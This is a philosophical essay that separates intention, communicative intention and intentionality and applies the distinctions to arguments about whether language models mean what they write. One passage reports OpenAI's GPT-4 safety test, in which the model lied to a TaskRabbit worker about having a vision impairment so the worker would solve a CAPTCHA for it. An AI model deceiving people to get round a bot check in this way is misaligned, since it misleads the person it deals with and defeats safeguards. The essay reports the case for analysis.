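# Intention, Communicative Intention and Intentionality in Language Models

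## What do intention, communicative intention and intentionality mean?

Intention, communicative intention and intentionality are three notions from the philosophy of mind and language. An *intention*, in the everyday sense, is a state of aiming at or being settled on doing something, and it guides what a person does. For example, someone who intends to catch the noon train packs beforehand and leaves the house in time. A *communicative intention* is the intention to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The British philosopher Paul Grice analysed it to explain what it is for a speaker to mean something. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something. Beliefs, fears, maps and sentences all have it, though none of them is an intention.

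People easily confuse intention, communicative intention and intentionality, because the words look alike and the notions are connected. The confusion matters in arguments about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, a critic who says that these models lack communicative intention has not yet said whether they have intentions or intentionality.

### Everyday intention

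Modern work on intention goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Her book *Intention* (1957) introduced the subject through three uses of the idea: people act intentionally, they act with a further intention, and they intend things for the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates these uses with the writing of the entry itself. The writer types words intentionally, types them with the intention of producing an introductory sentence, and intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, even on a day when the writer types nothing. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word changes its sense from one use to the next. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* contrasts it with the word "bank", which has unrelated senses. A good account of intention therefore has to explain how the three uses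 are related.

According to Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, roughly the sense in which one asks for a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, but someone who replies "for no particular reason" accepts it, because they grant that there could have been a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" is a harder case, since it does answer a "Why?" but gives a cause rather than a reason. Much of the early part of *Intention* is about separating the two.

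The same movements can be described in many ways, and the agent may be aware of only some of them. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down on a pump handle and so pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. Suppose he wants the household dead. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is working the pump, and further questions show that he is filling the tank and thereby poisoning the people in the house. Each answer gives the intention with which he does the thing before it. Suppose instead that he knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. In Anscombe's view, this is not the kind of answer that makes the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead counts the poisoning as something he does intentionally without intending it.

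An intention for the future also differs from a forecast, even when both are expressed in the same words, such as "I am going to be late." Anscombe told them apart by noting that a person would justify a forecast with evidence and an intention with reasons for acting. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, retells the example that made this point famous. A shopper has a list, and a detective who follows the shopper writes a second list of what goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief ought to match the world, whereas a person with an intention tries to make the world match it.

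The American philosopher Michael Bratman began with intentions about the future and then turned to intentional action. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) described people as "planning creatures" and argued that an intention is a distinct state of mind, not just a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, a person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to *intend* to do both.

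Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gave two reasons for forming intentions in advance rather than deciding each thing as it comes up. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it early, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention and his other plans together limit how he can get from the hotel to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two. Earlier intentions thus provide what Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility" on the options a person later considers.

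An intention normally controls what a person does when the time comes, and until then the person tends not to reconsider it. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. It may be reasonable to go in anyway, even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the concert, because comparing again takes time and can upset other plans. But if they come to believe the plan is impossible, they have to think again, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they cannot do.

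Bratman also distinguished intending to do something from doing it intentionally. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, trying to hit a target in each, but knows that the machines are linked so that only one target can be hit. The player hits the first target by skill, and so hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit the first target, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the second, and would have two intentions while knowing that both could not succeed. Yet trying for both is a sensible strategy. Bratman concluded that one can hit a target intentionally without having intended, in the planning sense, to hit it. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The phrase "aiming at or being settled on" covers both the player, who aims at each target, and the traveller,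 who has settled on a flight.

But guiding a movement takes more than causing it. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and this intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he did not shake intentionally. Some philosophers think a causal theory can explain what went wrong between the intention and the movement, while others think the problem is hopeless.

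### Communicative intention

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished *natural* meaning from *nonnatural* meaning, which he wanted to analyse. Spots that mean measles are an example of natural meaning, and three rings on the bell of a bus that mean the bus is full are an example of nonnatural meaning. Grice offered several tests for the difference. If the spots meant measles, the patient had measles. But three rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rings by mistake when it is half empty. One can also infer from the rings that somebody meant something by them, or should have, whereas nobody means anything by a rash.

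The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson had already proposed a causal account of meaning. Roughly, a sign has meaning if it tends to produce some attitude in an audience and that attitude tends to produce the sign in a speaker, given enough conditioning. Grice objected that a regular link between a sign and a belief is not enough for meaning. People who think they are going to a dance tend to put on a tail coat, and those who see them do it tend to conclude that they are going to a dance, but putting on a tail coat does not for that reason *mean* that one is going to a dance.

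Grice's own formula was that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". In *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969) Grice set the idea out clause by clause. A speaker S means something by uttering x if and only if, for some audience A, S utters x intending:

1. that A respond in a particular way, for instance by coming to believe that p;
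2. that A recognise that S intends this response;
3. that A respond in this way on the basis of that recognition.

Grice's 1957 wording refers to itself ("this intention"), which looks paradoxical, although he denied that it was. The definition no longer looks circular when it is split into clauses, because each clause refers only to the ones before it.

The examples show why Grice wanted all three clauses. Suppose someone leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe that B did it. The intention to produce this belief satisfies clause 1. But the scheme works only if the detective thinks B dropped the handkerchief, so the person who planted it doesn't want the detective to recognise that intention. Clause 2 therefore rules the case out, which seems right because nobody has *told* the detective anything.

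Herod has the head of John the Baptist brought to Salome on a platter. He intends her to believe that John is dead and, since he acts openly, he also intends her to recognise that intention. Clauses 1 and 2 therefore hold, but Grice did not think that Herod meant, in the nonnatural sense, that John was dead. Salome would have believed it even if she had come across the head by accident, so her recognition of Herod's intention plays no part in producing the belief, and Herod can hardly be relying on it. Clause 3 excludes such cases, and so distinguishes telling people something from deliberately letting them know it.

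The same difference holds between showing someone a photograph and showing him a drawing. A photograph of Mr Y being much too familiar with a man's wife will make the man suspicious whether someone shows it to him or leaves it in his room by accident. A drawing of the scene might be a doodle, so it will persuade him of something only if he thinks the person showing it is trying to inform him. The drawing, or at least the showing of it, therefore means something, while the photograph does not. The same contrast applies to a policeman who stops a car by waving and one who stops it by standing in its way.

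Grice added that an audience responds "on the basis of" recognising an intention only if the recognition is a *reason* for the response. Suppose a man blushes whenever he hears a certain grunt and recognises that the grunter wants him to blush. His recognition of the intention causes the blush, but Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything. For the recognition to be a reason, the response has to be something the audience can in some way control, such as accepting a claim or leaving a room, but not blushing. The analysis therefore includes conditions on the hearer as well as the speaker, or at least on what the speaker takes the hearer to be like.

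Grice said he did not want to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Speakers seldom formulate their intentions. We presume that they intend to convey what people normally convey with those words, and when in doubt we look at the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

The three clauses define *speaker meaning*, which is what a speaker means by an utterance on an occasion. *Sentence meaning* is what the words mean under the conventions of the language, in their context. The two often differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The sentence means only that the man has no conviction so far, but a speaker who uses it will often mean that he has committed a crime and will be convicted.

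Grice held that speaker meaning comes first, and that what a sentence means in general depends, to a first approximation, on what people intend to bring about by using it. He conceded that this order of explanation was controversial, and one of his own examples fits it awkwardly. A red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be very odd to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by the light's turning red just now. Grice found "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions" in such cases but didn't say which sort.

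### Intentionality

In philosophy, "intentionality" means the mind's being directed at an object, and it has no special tie to plans or purposes. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, to stretch or aim at something. The German philosopher Franz Brentano took the notion from medieval Aristotelians in 1874 and used it to separate the mental from the physical. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Brentano held that every mental phenomenon contains an object in itself and that no physical phenomenon does. For example, a person can't see without seeing something, or hope without hoping for something. The object need not exist, since a child can hope for a unicorn.

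The American philosopher John Searle kept the notion of intentionality but denied that every mental state has it. Beliefs, fears, hopes and desires do, he wrote in *Intentionality* (1983), but some forms of nervousness and undirected anxiety are not about anything. A state with intentionality typically has a *content*, which is what it represents to be so and hence what makes it true or false, accurate or inaccurate. It also has a *mode*, such as belief or desire. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of University of Western Ontario lecture notes on Searle's book, writes this as S(p), where S is the mode and p is the content. Believing that the window is open and wanting it to be open have the same content but different modes. What counts as success depends on the mode. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. This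 generalizes Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective.

Searle treated intending as just one of the mental states that are about things, alongside believing, hoping and fearing. He warned that the likeness between "intentionality" and "intention" is a pun, and that it wrongly suggests intending has a privileged place among these states. A person can believe that it is raining without intending anything by it or about it. The adjective "intentional" is even more confusing because it serves both nouns. An intentional insult is one that somebody meant to give, while an intentional state, in the philosophers' sense, is one that is about something. A fear of dogs is an intentional state in this second sense, though nobody adopts it on purpose. "Intensionality", with an s, is a term of logic for the failure of extensionality, as when "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney"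 apply to the same animals but differ in meaning.

Maps and sentences are also about things, and philosophers ask where this aboutness comes from. *Derived* intentionality is aboutness that a thing gets from the minds that make or use it, while *original* intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself. In Searle's view, mental states have the original kind and words have only the derived kind. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates the difference by comparing a person's thought with a thermometer's reading. A person who looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog in it is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C when the air is colder is malfunctioning, but it has not made a mistake, and its reading is about the temperature only because people designed it and read it that way.

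Keshet's definition of original intentionality, which the paper calls "intrinsic", also requires the state to have meaning *for the subject* that is in it. This is a stronger condition than independence from outside interpreters. For example, a bee may have an inner record of where a flower is that guides its flight, can be wrong, and doesn't depend on any observer. One could accept this record as a case of original intentionality without deciding whether it means anything to the bee.

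### How the three notions are related

A communicative intention is an ordinary intention with a special content, in which the speaker intends to produce a response in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Every intention, communicative or not, has intentionality, because it is about something, namely what the person intends to do. But an intention need not be communicative, since someone can intend to boil an egg without involving an audience. Other states also have intentionality without being intentions. For example, a belief about the egg is about something but doesn't aim at anything.

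A system with no states that are about anything would therefore have no intentions, and a system with no intentions would have no communicative intentions. But a system might have intentions without having communicative ones, and it might have states that are about the world without having any intentions.

| Case | Is it about something? | Everyday intention? | Communicative intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
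| A street map | Yes, by derived intentionality | None in the map | None in the map, though its maker may have had one |
| A belief that it will rain | Yes, by original intentionality | No | No |
| A cat stalking a mouse | Yes: the cat's perceptions and its aim concern the mouse | Yes, if aiming at something is enough | No |
| A person warning a friend that the ice is thin | Yes: original in the speaker's mind, derived in the words | Yes | Yes |

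The friend on the ice is the standard case for Grice. The speaker wants the friend to believe that the ice is thin, wants the friend to recognise that this is the point of the remark, and counts on the friend to believe it for that reason, before any cracking provides evidence. The cat wants the mouse not to recognise anything. Whether the cat has an intention depends on how we define the word. Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions, although they cannot express them. Some of the philosophers who followed her distinguish acting for a reason, which in their view involves knowing what one is doing and why, from the merely purposive behaviour of other animals. The cat does aim at the mouse and adjust its movements accordingly, which is enough under the definition of everyday intention as aiming *or* being settled, even though the cat probably makes no plans for later.

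### Interpretation or inner states?

The table's entries for the cat are based on how cats behave, not on an examination of what happens inside them. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether behaviour can settle such questions, and their disagreement affects every verdict about machines.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, sorts the main positions into "deep" and "shallow" theories. In deep theories, beliefs and desires are internal states that represent how things are or should be, and that a system can use to reason and make decisions. A *representation* here is an internal state that carries information about something, is used by the system for that information, and can be wrong. Some deep theorists, above all Jerry Fodor, think these states are sentence-like, with parts that recombine. Deep theories count an action as intentional only if these internal states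 cause it in the right way.

Shallow theories treat beliefs and desires as dispositions of the whole system, like character traits. To believe that it will rain is to be disposed, in a wide range of situations, to act in ways that would be appropriate if it were going to rain, given one's other beliefs and desires. These views are usually called *interpretationism*, and they hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them best explains and predicts its behaviour. Their best-known defenders are the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

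Dennett's version turns on three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance one works from the laws of physics and the thing's current state. From the design stance one assumes that it will do what its makers, or natural selection, shaped it to do. From the *intentional stance* one works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. An animal is short of water and has a pool in view, so one expects it to go to the pool, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting there. Against a chess computer no other stance is practicable. One has to ask what it wants to capture and what it expects its opponent to do. For Dennett any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really is a believer. (His "intentional" comes from "intentionality", and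 the stance attributes beliefs as much as intentions.)

Dennett's intentional stance justifies attributing a belief only when it gives predictive power that the other stances could not feasibly give, and the belief should have no richer content than the predictions need. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer, but not as one with beliefs about rooms and boilers, since it cannot tell these from anything else. He called himself a mild realist about beliefs because the pattern in the behaviour is there whether or not anyone notices it.

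One argument for the shallow view is that people constantly attribute beliefs to one another while knowing almost nothing about what goes on inside one another's heads. Dennett also argued that any line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that are just convenient to describe that way would be arbitrary. A deep theorist will reply that the difference lies in the inner states, and will cite Blockhead, a thought experiment that the American philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes Blockhead as a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges for one that fits. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but few people would say that it thinks. An interpretationist can answer that no such database could exist, so intuitions about it count for little.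 Millière and Buckner add that language models are not literally Blockheads. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

Frankish adopts the shallow approach partly because it gives language models the benefit of the doubt by setting no conditions on their internal workings. A model that fails to qualify as having some attitude by this lenient standard is unlikely to qualify by a stricter one. But a deep theorist would need evidence about the model's internal mechanism, as well as success by the lenient standard, before accepting that it has the attitude.

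### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner describe two stages of training. In *pretraining*, developers feed the network text and code, often trillions of words, split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the ones so far, $P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1})$, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. After "To be or not to", a trained network gives a high probability to "be". To write text, it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the computation on the longer text. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing any text plausibly but unreliable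 at following instructions or holding a conversation. In *post-training*, developers train the base model further, first on examples of prompts with suitable replies, then on human rankings of its own replies, and nowadays also by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, which makes the steps that led to a successful attempt more likely in future. The result is a *post-trained model*, the kind people use in a chatbot.

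This description does not rule out questions about a language model's beliefs or intentions. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such questions cannot arise because the model only predicts the next token. The inference overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction. It also treats the training objective as a full account of what the model does, but what the model does depends on what its weights have come to compute.

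## Where do arguments about language models confuse the three senses?

Much of the debate about whether language models "mean" anything goes back to *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Bender and Koller. They argued that a system that learns only from text cannot, even in principle, learn what the text means. Their argument depends on a definition of meaning that ties communicative intention to intentionality.

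### Bender and Koller's definition

Bender and Koller call the observable side of language *form*. Marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the tongue are all form. *Meaning* is a relation between forms and what people use them to get across:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions in a language, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $E \times I$ contains every possible pairing of the two. $M$ contains only the pairs $(e, i)$ in which people can use the expression $e$ to evoke the intent $i$. For example, it pairs "Open the window!" with the intent to get a listener to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$.

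Bender and Koller distinguish this from *conventional meaning*, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context. They write it as a second relation, $C \subseteq E \times S$, where $S$ is the set of these "standing" meanings. They leave open what standing meanings are, except that each must have an interpretation, such as a way to test whether it is true in a model of the world.

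In conversation, a speaker chooses an expression whose standing meaning suits their intent. The listener works back from the expression to its standing meaning, and from there to the intent. That last step can take guesswork. For example, a listener who hears "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon" has to realise that "a Napoleon" is a pose with one hand inside the coat.

These communicative intents are looser than Grice's communicative intentions. Bender and Koller's examples are conveying information, asking for something and socialising, and their definition doesn't require the speaker to want the effect to come about through the hearer's recognition of the intention. But they do require communicative intents to be "about something that is outside of language", a condition Grice's three clauses don't include. Someone who asks when Malala Yousafzai was born has an intent about a real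 person. Bank accounts, computer file systems and imaginary worlds also count as outside language.

This condition makes intentionality a requirement for communicative intention, so a system with no states about anything outside language has no communicative intents by definition. But a system could have states about the world without having any communicative intents.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the underwater cable between them. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

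As long as A only wants to chat about the day, O may go undetected. But then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, but it has noticed that B answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

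O couldn't pick out a coconut if someone put one in front of it, which is a failure of reference. It also can't tell what A hopes to get from B by sending the instructions, which is a failure to recognise a communicative intention. But O has plenty of everyday intentions. It cuts the cable because it is lonely, and it aims to make A believe that it is B. O doesn't want A to recognise this aim, so it is like the person in Grice's example who plants a handkerchief for the detective to find.

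The story also supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. Bender and Koller conclude that O has not *learned* the relations $M$ and $C$, which doesn't imply that O's messages fall outside those relations. By their definition, $M$ pairs "Cool idea, great job!" with the intents that people can use it to evoke, whoever sends it. They write that A reconstructs "the conventional meaning English associates with O's utterances". They also say that O's utterances do not make sense, and that it is A who can make sense of them. The two remarks are consistent if the first is about what the words mean and the second is about what O means.

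### The stochastic parrot

A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned about the risks of ever larger language models. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings linguistic forms together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. In a much-quoted sentence, they wrote that no communicative intent lies behind a language model's text, and that the text doesn't draw on a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking.

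Their reason is that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and that the machine can't do this. That is some reason to doubt that language models have communicative intentions, but it has little to do with whether they have a model of the world. A cat keeps track of a mouse without ever having shared a thought with a listener. A model of someone else's mind doesn't depend on talking to them either, since a card player can silently work out what the others believe about their chances. To find out whether a network models the world or other minds, researchers have to examine what it computes.

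Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models represent one aspect of the reader's mind. Kwon used a *linear probe*, a simple statistical classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to detect whether the person who sent the prompt wanted something recognised or evaluated. The probe distinguished the two in all six models Kwon examined, and also in base models. This counts against the claim that language models have no model of the reader, because the person who sends the prompt also reads the reply.

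But it doesn't show that the models have communicative intentions of their own. Grice's speaker needs some idea of what the audience will recognise, so a model of the reader is necessary for a communicative intention, but it isn't sufficient. Kwon's probe detected a record of somebody else's intention, and three of the six models did not act on it by default.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also suggest testing for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. But accountability is different from communicative intent. A bank is accountable for its form letters even if nobody there thought about the particular letter a customer received. A small child who says the dog has got out wants people to believe it, though nobody would hold the child accountable for a mistake.

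They conclude that if one side of a conversation has no meaning, the other side's grasp of its "implicit meaning" is an illusion. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that this would at most be an illusion about *speaker* meaning. They imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse then tests a patient. The nurse is wrong about what the doctor meant, but it would be bizarre to say that the nurse only imagined that the sentence had a meaning.

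### One argument in three senses

The sceptical case often comes down to a short argument:

1. Language models have no intentions.
2. Without intention there is no meaning.
3. So what language models write is not about the world.

What the premises say depends on which of the three notions "intention" stands for.

| Notion | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday intention | A model does not aim at anything and is not settled on doing anything | Words have no content unless their producer has some aim or plan |
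| Communicative intention | A model never intends to affect a reader through the reader's recognition of that intention | Words have no content unless their producer has an intention of this kind |
| Intentionality | No state of a model is about anything | Words have no content unless their producer has states that are about something |

If the argument is about intentionality, premise 1 needs evidence about the model's internal states. Showing that the model has no plans or no wish to communicate isn't enough. Premise 2 fails as it stands, because a departure board at a railway station has no thoughts about trains, yet the words "Platform 4" on it are about a platform. The obvious repair is to say that the board's words get their content from its designers.

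As Stone and Stojnić point out, this repair doesn't carry over easily to chatbots. Engineers decided how the board should word each piece of information, but no engineer decided that a chatbot's reply should contain a particular phrase. Still, a chatbot's words could get their content from the people who already speak the language. Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that this dependence on an existing language distinguishes the aboutness of words from that of mental states. If Grindrod is right, it is a mistake to infer that a model's output is meaningless because the model has no mental states that are about anything.

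For communicative intention, premise 1 is more plausible but still needs evidence. Premise 2 could be about speaker meaning or sentence meaning. If it is about speaker meaning, it is true by Grice's definition, but it shows only that the *model* means nothing by its words. To support the conclusion that the text isn't about the world, premise 2 has to be about sentence meaning, and that claim is disputed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend it in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that specific intentions are often needed to settle which meaning an ambiguous expression has. A speaker may have such an intention implicitly, without being able to put it into words.

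The everyday sense of "intention" adds little. Premise 1 still needs evidence, and its truth depends partly on whether deep or shallow theories of mind are right. As for premise 2, merely having an aim doesn't give words content. Someone who types "asdf" to test a keyboard has an aim, but the letters mean nothing. If a lack of aims did deprive words of meaning, this would presumably be because the missing aims included communicative intentions. And if "meaning" covers the content of mental states as well as words, premise 2 is false, because a belief has content without having an aim.

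Communicative intentions are a kind of everyday intention, and all intentions are about something, so premise 1 is easiest to defend for communicative intention. But premise 2 is easiest to defend for intentionality, since it then requires the least of whoever produces the words. A sceptic who defends premise 1 for communicative intention and premise 2 for intentionality has two fairly plausible premises, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

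### The same confusions among defenders

People who defend language models also shift between the senses, but in the models' favor. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, start by treating communicative intention as separable from meaning and reference. They also distinguish two views of intent. On the *semantic* view, a system has intent if its words come from an internal representation of their meaning. On the *pragmatic* view, it has intent if it produces a sentence in order to achieve something, which would involve planning.

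Piantadosi and Hill hold that a model's internal states have meaning because of how they relate to one another, a view known as conceptual role theory. They conclude that the model's utterances have "semantic intent" corresponding to those roles. Even if the internal states do have such meaning, "intent" is a misleading word for it. A court interpreter who translates a witness's words as "I saw him take the money" has to represent what the sentence means, and that representation shapes the translation. But the interpreter doesn't mean that he or she saw anyone take the money. So a system could have semantic intent in this sense without meaning what it says.

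The pragmatic view is closer to everyday intention. Piantadosi and Hill think that large models probably do a kind of implicit planning, in which they represent the current situation and weigh the consequences of what they might say, though they concede that this planning is less explicit and sophisticated than a person's. Even if they are right, such planning would satisfy at most the first of Grice's clauses, that the speaker intends some response. A model could plan to produce a belief in its reader without planning for the reader to recognise that intention, or to form the belief because of that recognition.

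Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs, goals and communicative intentions of the likely author of the text so far. These representations can then influence the model's output as a person's intentions influence what they say. Andreas limits the claim to a "specific, narrow sense" and describes such models as building blocks for systems that communicate intentionally. Without that restriction, readers could easily confuse representing an intention with having one. A novelist writing a murderer's dialogue has to represent the murderer's intentions and let them guide the words, but doesn't intend to kill anyone.

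*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses a stronger example from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The testers gave GPT-4 access to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring freelance workers, and it asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which had been prompted to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

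Millière and Buckner think this might challenge some versions of the claim that language models cannot form communicative intentions, but they stress that it is a single anecdote about a system that outsiders could not examine. It most directly supports an everyday intention, since the model pursued a goal and chose its words to serve it. The reasoning they quote concerns what the worker should not find out and includes nothing about the worker recognising an intention.

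Philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that means what it says. They base this on how people make sense of a chatbot by attributing beliefs, desires and abilities to it together. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be, or where Grice's account of such intentions goes wrong.

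The word "intentional" also causes confusion because it can mean either done on purpose or about something. Frankish defines intentional actions as those done for a reason, which is the first sense, but then calls "intentional" a technical term meaning "about or directed to something – a goal in this case", which is the second. Frankish later replaces the question of whether language models perform intentional actions with whether they are intentional systems in Dennett's sense, meaning that attributing beliefs and desires to them reliably predicts what they do.

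This replacement is defensible on Dennett's theory, because an intentional system acts rationally on its beliefs and desires and so acts for reasons. But someone who rejects the theory can accept the predictions without accepting that the system does anything on purpose. Dennett counts even a thermostat as a simple intentional system, but few people would say that it turns on the heating intentionally. Frankish also asks separately which desires a model has and denies that it has any communicative ones, so he doesn't rely on the word alone.

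Other writers who use Dennett's approach group several attributions together. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, treat "understanding and intentionality" as a pair of unobservable mental states that people attribute to one another because it helps them predict behaviour. But these attributions may not be equally useful. Assuming that a chatbot believes Paris is in France might help predict its answers, while assuming that it wants anyone else to believe so adds nothing.

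### Keeping the three apart

In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) blame much of the confusion on the assumption that "language", "meaning" and "understanding" each name a single thing. They imagine someone carrying a heavy load who calls out "door!" One listener may be able to use the word correctly in sentences, another may be able to point to a door, and a third may realise that the speaker wants help. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering the speaker's intent, which in Sahlgren and Carlsson's view mainly fits the third listener.

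They also argue that the definition has an odd consequence. A simple scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables can sort a caller's replies into a few intents and act on its own plan. If understanding means recovering intents, this chatbot would understand language better than a model that comes close to human performance in reading comprehension.

Sahlgren and Carlsson's reply to the octopus test separates agency from knowledge of the world. An octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already want to communicate and have some idea of what communication is. If it were only a language model, it would have no reason to reply to anyone unprompted. They consider separately what the octopus could learn, supposing that it had tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for twenty years. It still couldn't recognise a bear, but it might well have something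 sensible to say about fending one off with sticks.

They were right on that practical point, since chatbots now give usable advice about bears. Bender and Koller had argued that more text would not help, because people constantly think of new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a model can give good replies to new questions without having memorised them. Its success removes one reason for thinking that its internal states can't be about bears, though it doesn't establish that any of them are.

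Sahlgren and Carlsson are less careful when they discuss Dennett. They predict that people will soon habitually say that machines understand them and have "intents, wishes, and even feelings". They write that machines need not have these in the way that humans do, but that such terms will best explain the machines' behaviour. But they would have to show this for each term separately. Saying that a machine understood a question might best explain its answer, even if attributing wishes or feelings to it explained nothing more.

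*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, explicitly separates aboutness from agency. It first discusses whether language models have communicative intentions. The philosopher Carlos Montemayor argued that GPT-3 had none, because it had no communicative goals and could not take part in joint activity. Attah, whom the review also discusses, attributes communicative intentions to models in a weak sense that depends on how freely a system can choose among possible outputs. Freire and colleagues doubt that a large range of choices is enough.

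Freire and colleagues then turn to intentionality in the philosophers' sense and consider Grindrod's argument that a model's words can be about things. They write that even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether the model connects its words to the world intentionally, so it doesn't justify attributing mental properties to the model. Yet a few paragraphs earlier they use "intentionality" for something "relevant to free will", which concerns agency rather than aboutness.

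### Bender and Koller's best defence

Bender and Koller could deny the confusion. On their theory, words connect to the world *because* people use them to convey intents about it. Speakers form standing meanings from their experience of such uses, then draw on those meanings to convey new intents. Learning a language therefore requires working out what other people are trying to communicate. The link between communicative intention and aboutness is then a thesis about how language works, and an opponent has to argue against it, not just point out that the two notions differ.

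Bender and Koller support their thesis with research on how children learn to speak. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers picked up a new word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone who spoke behind a screen. These findings suggest that children rely on working out what a speaker is attending to. But the thesis is about what is possible in principle, and the findings don't show that every possible learner must do the same.

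Bender and Koller address that stronger claim with a thought experiment about computer code. Suppose a language model reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They argue that the model could not learn how to execute a program, because the code alone doesn't contain that information. Critics pointed out that programmers often include tests in their code, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn something about meaning from these tests, provided its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

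They also restrict the argument to systems that learn *only* by predicting text. They say it doesn't apply, for example, to a system that learns from reading comprehension exercises, because these specify how one piece of text relates to another in meaning. It also doesn't rule out learning from text combined with images or other records of the world. Their argument therefore applies most directly to base models, and would need further support to apply to post-trained ones.

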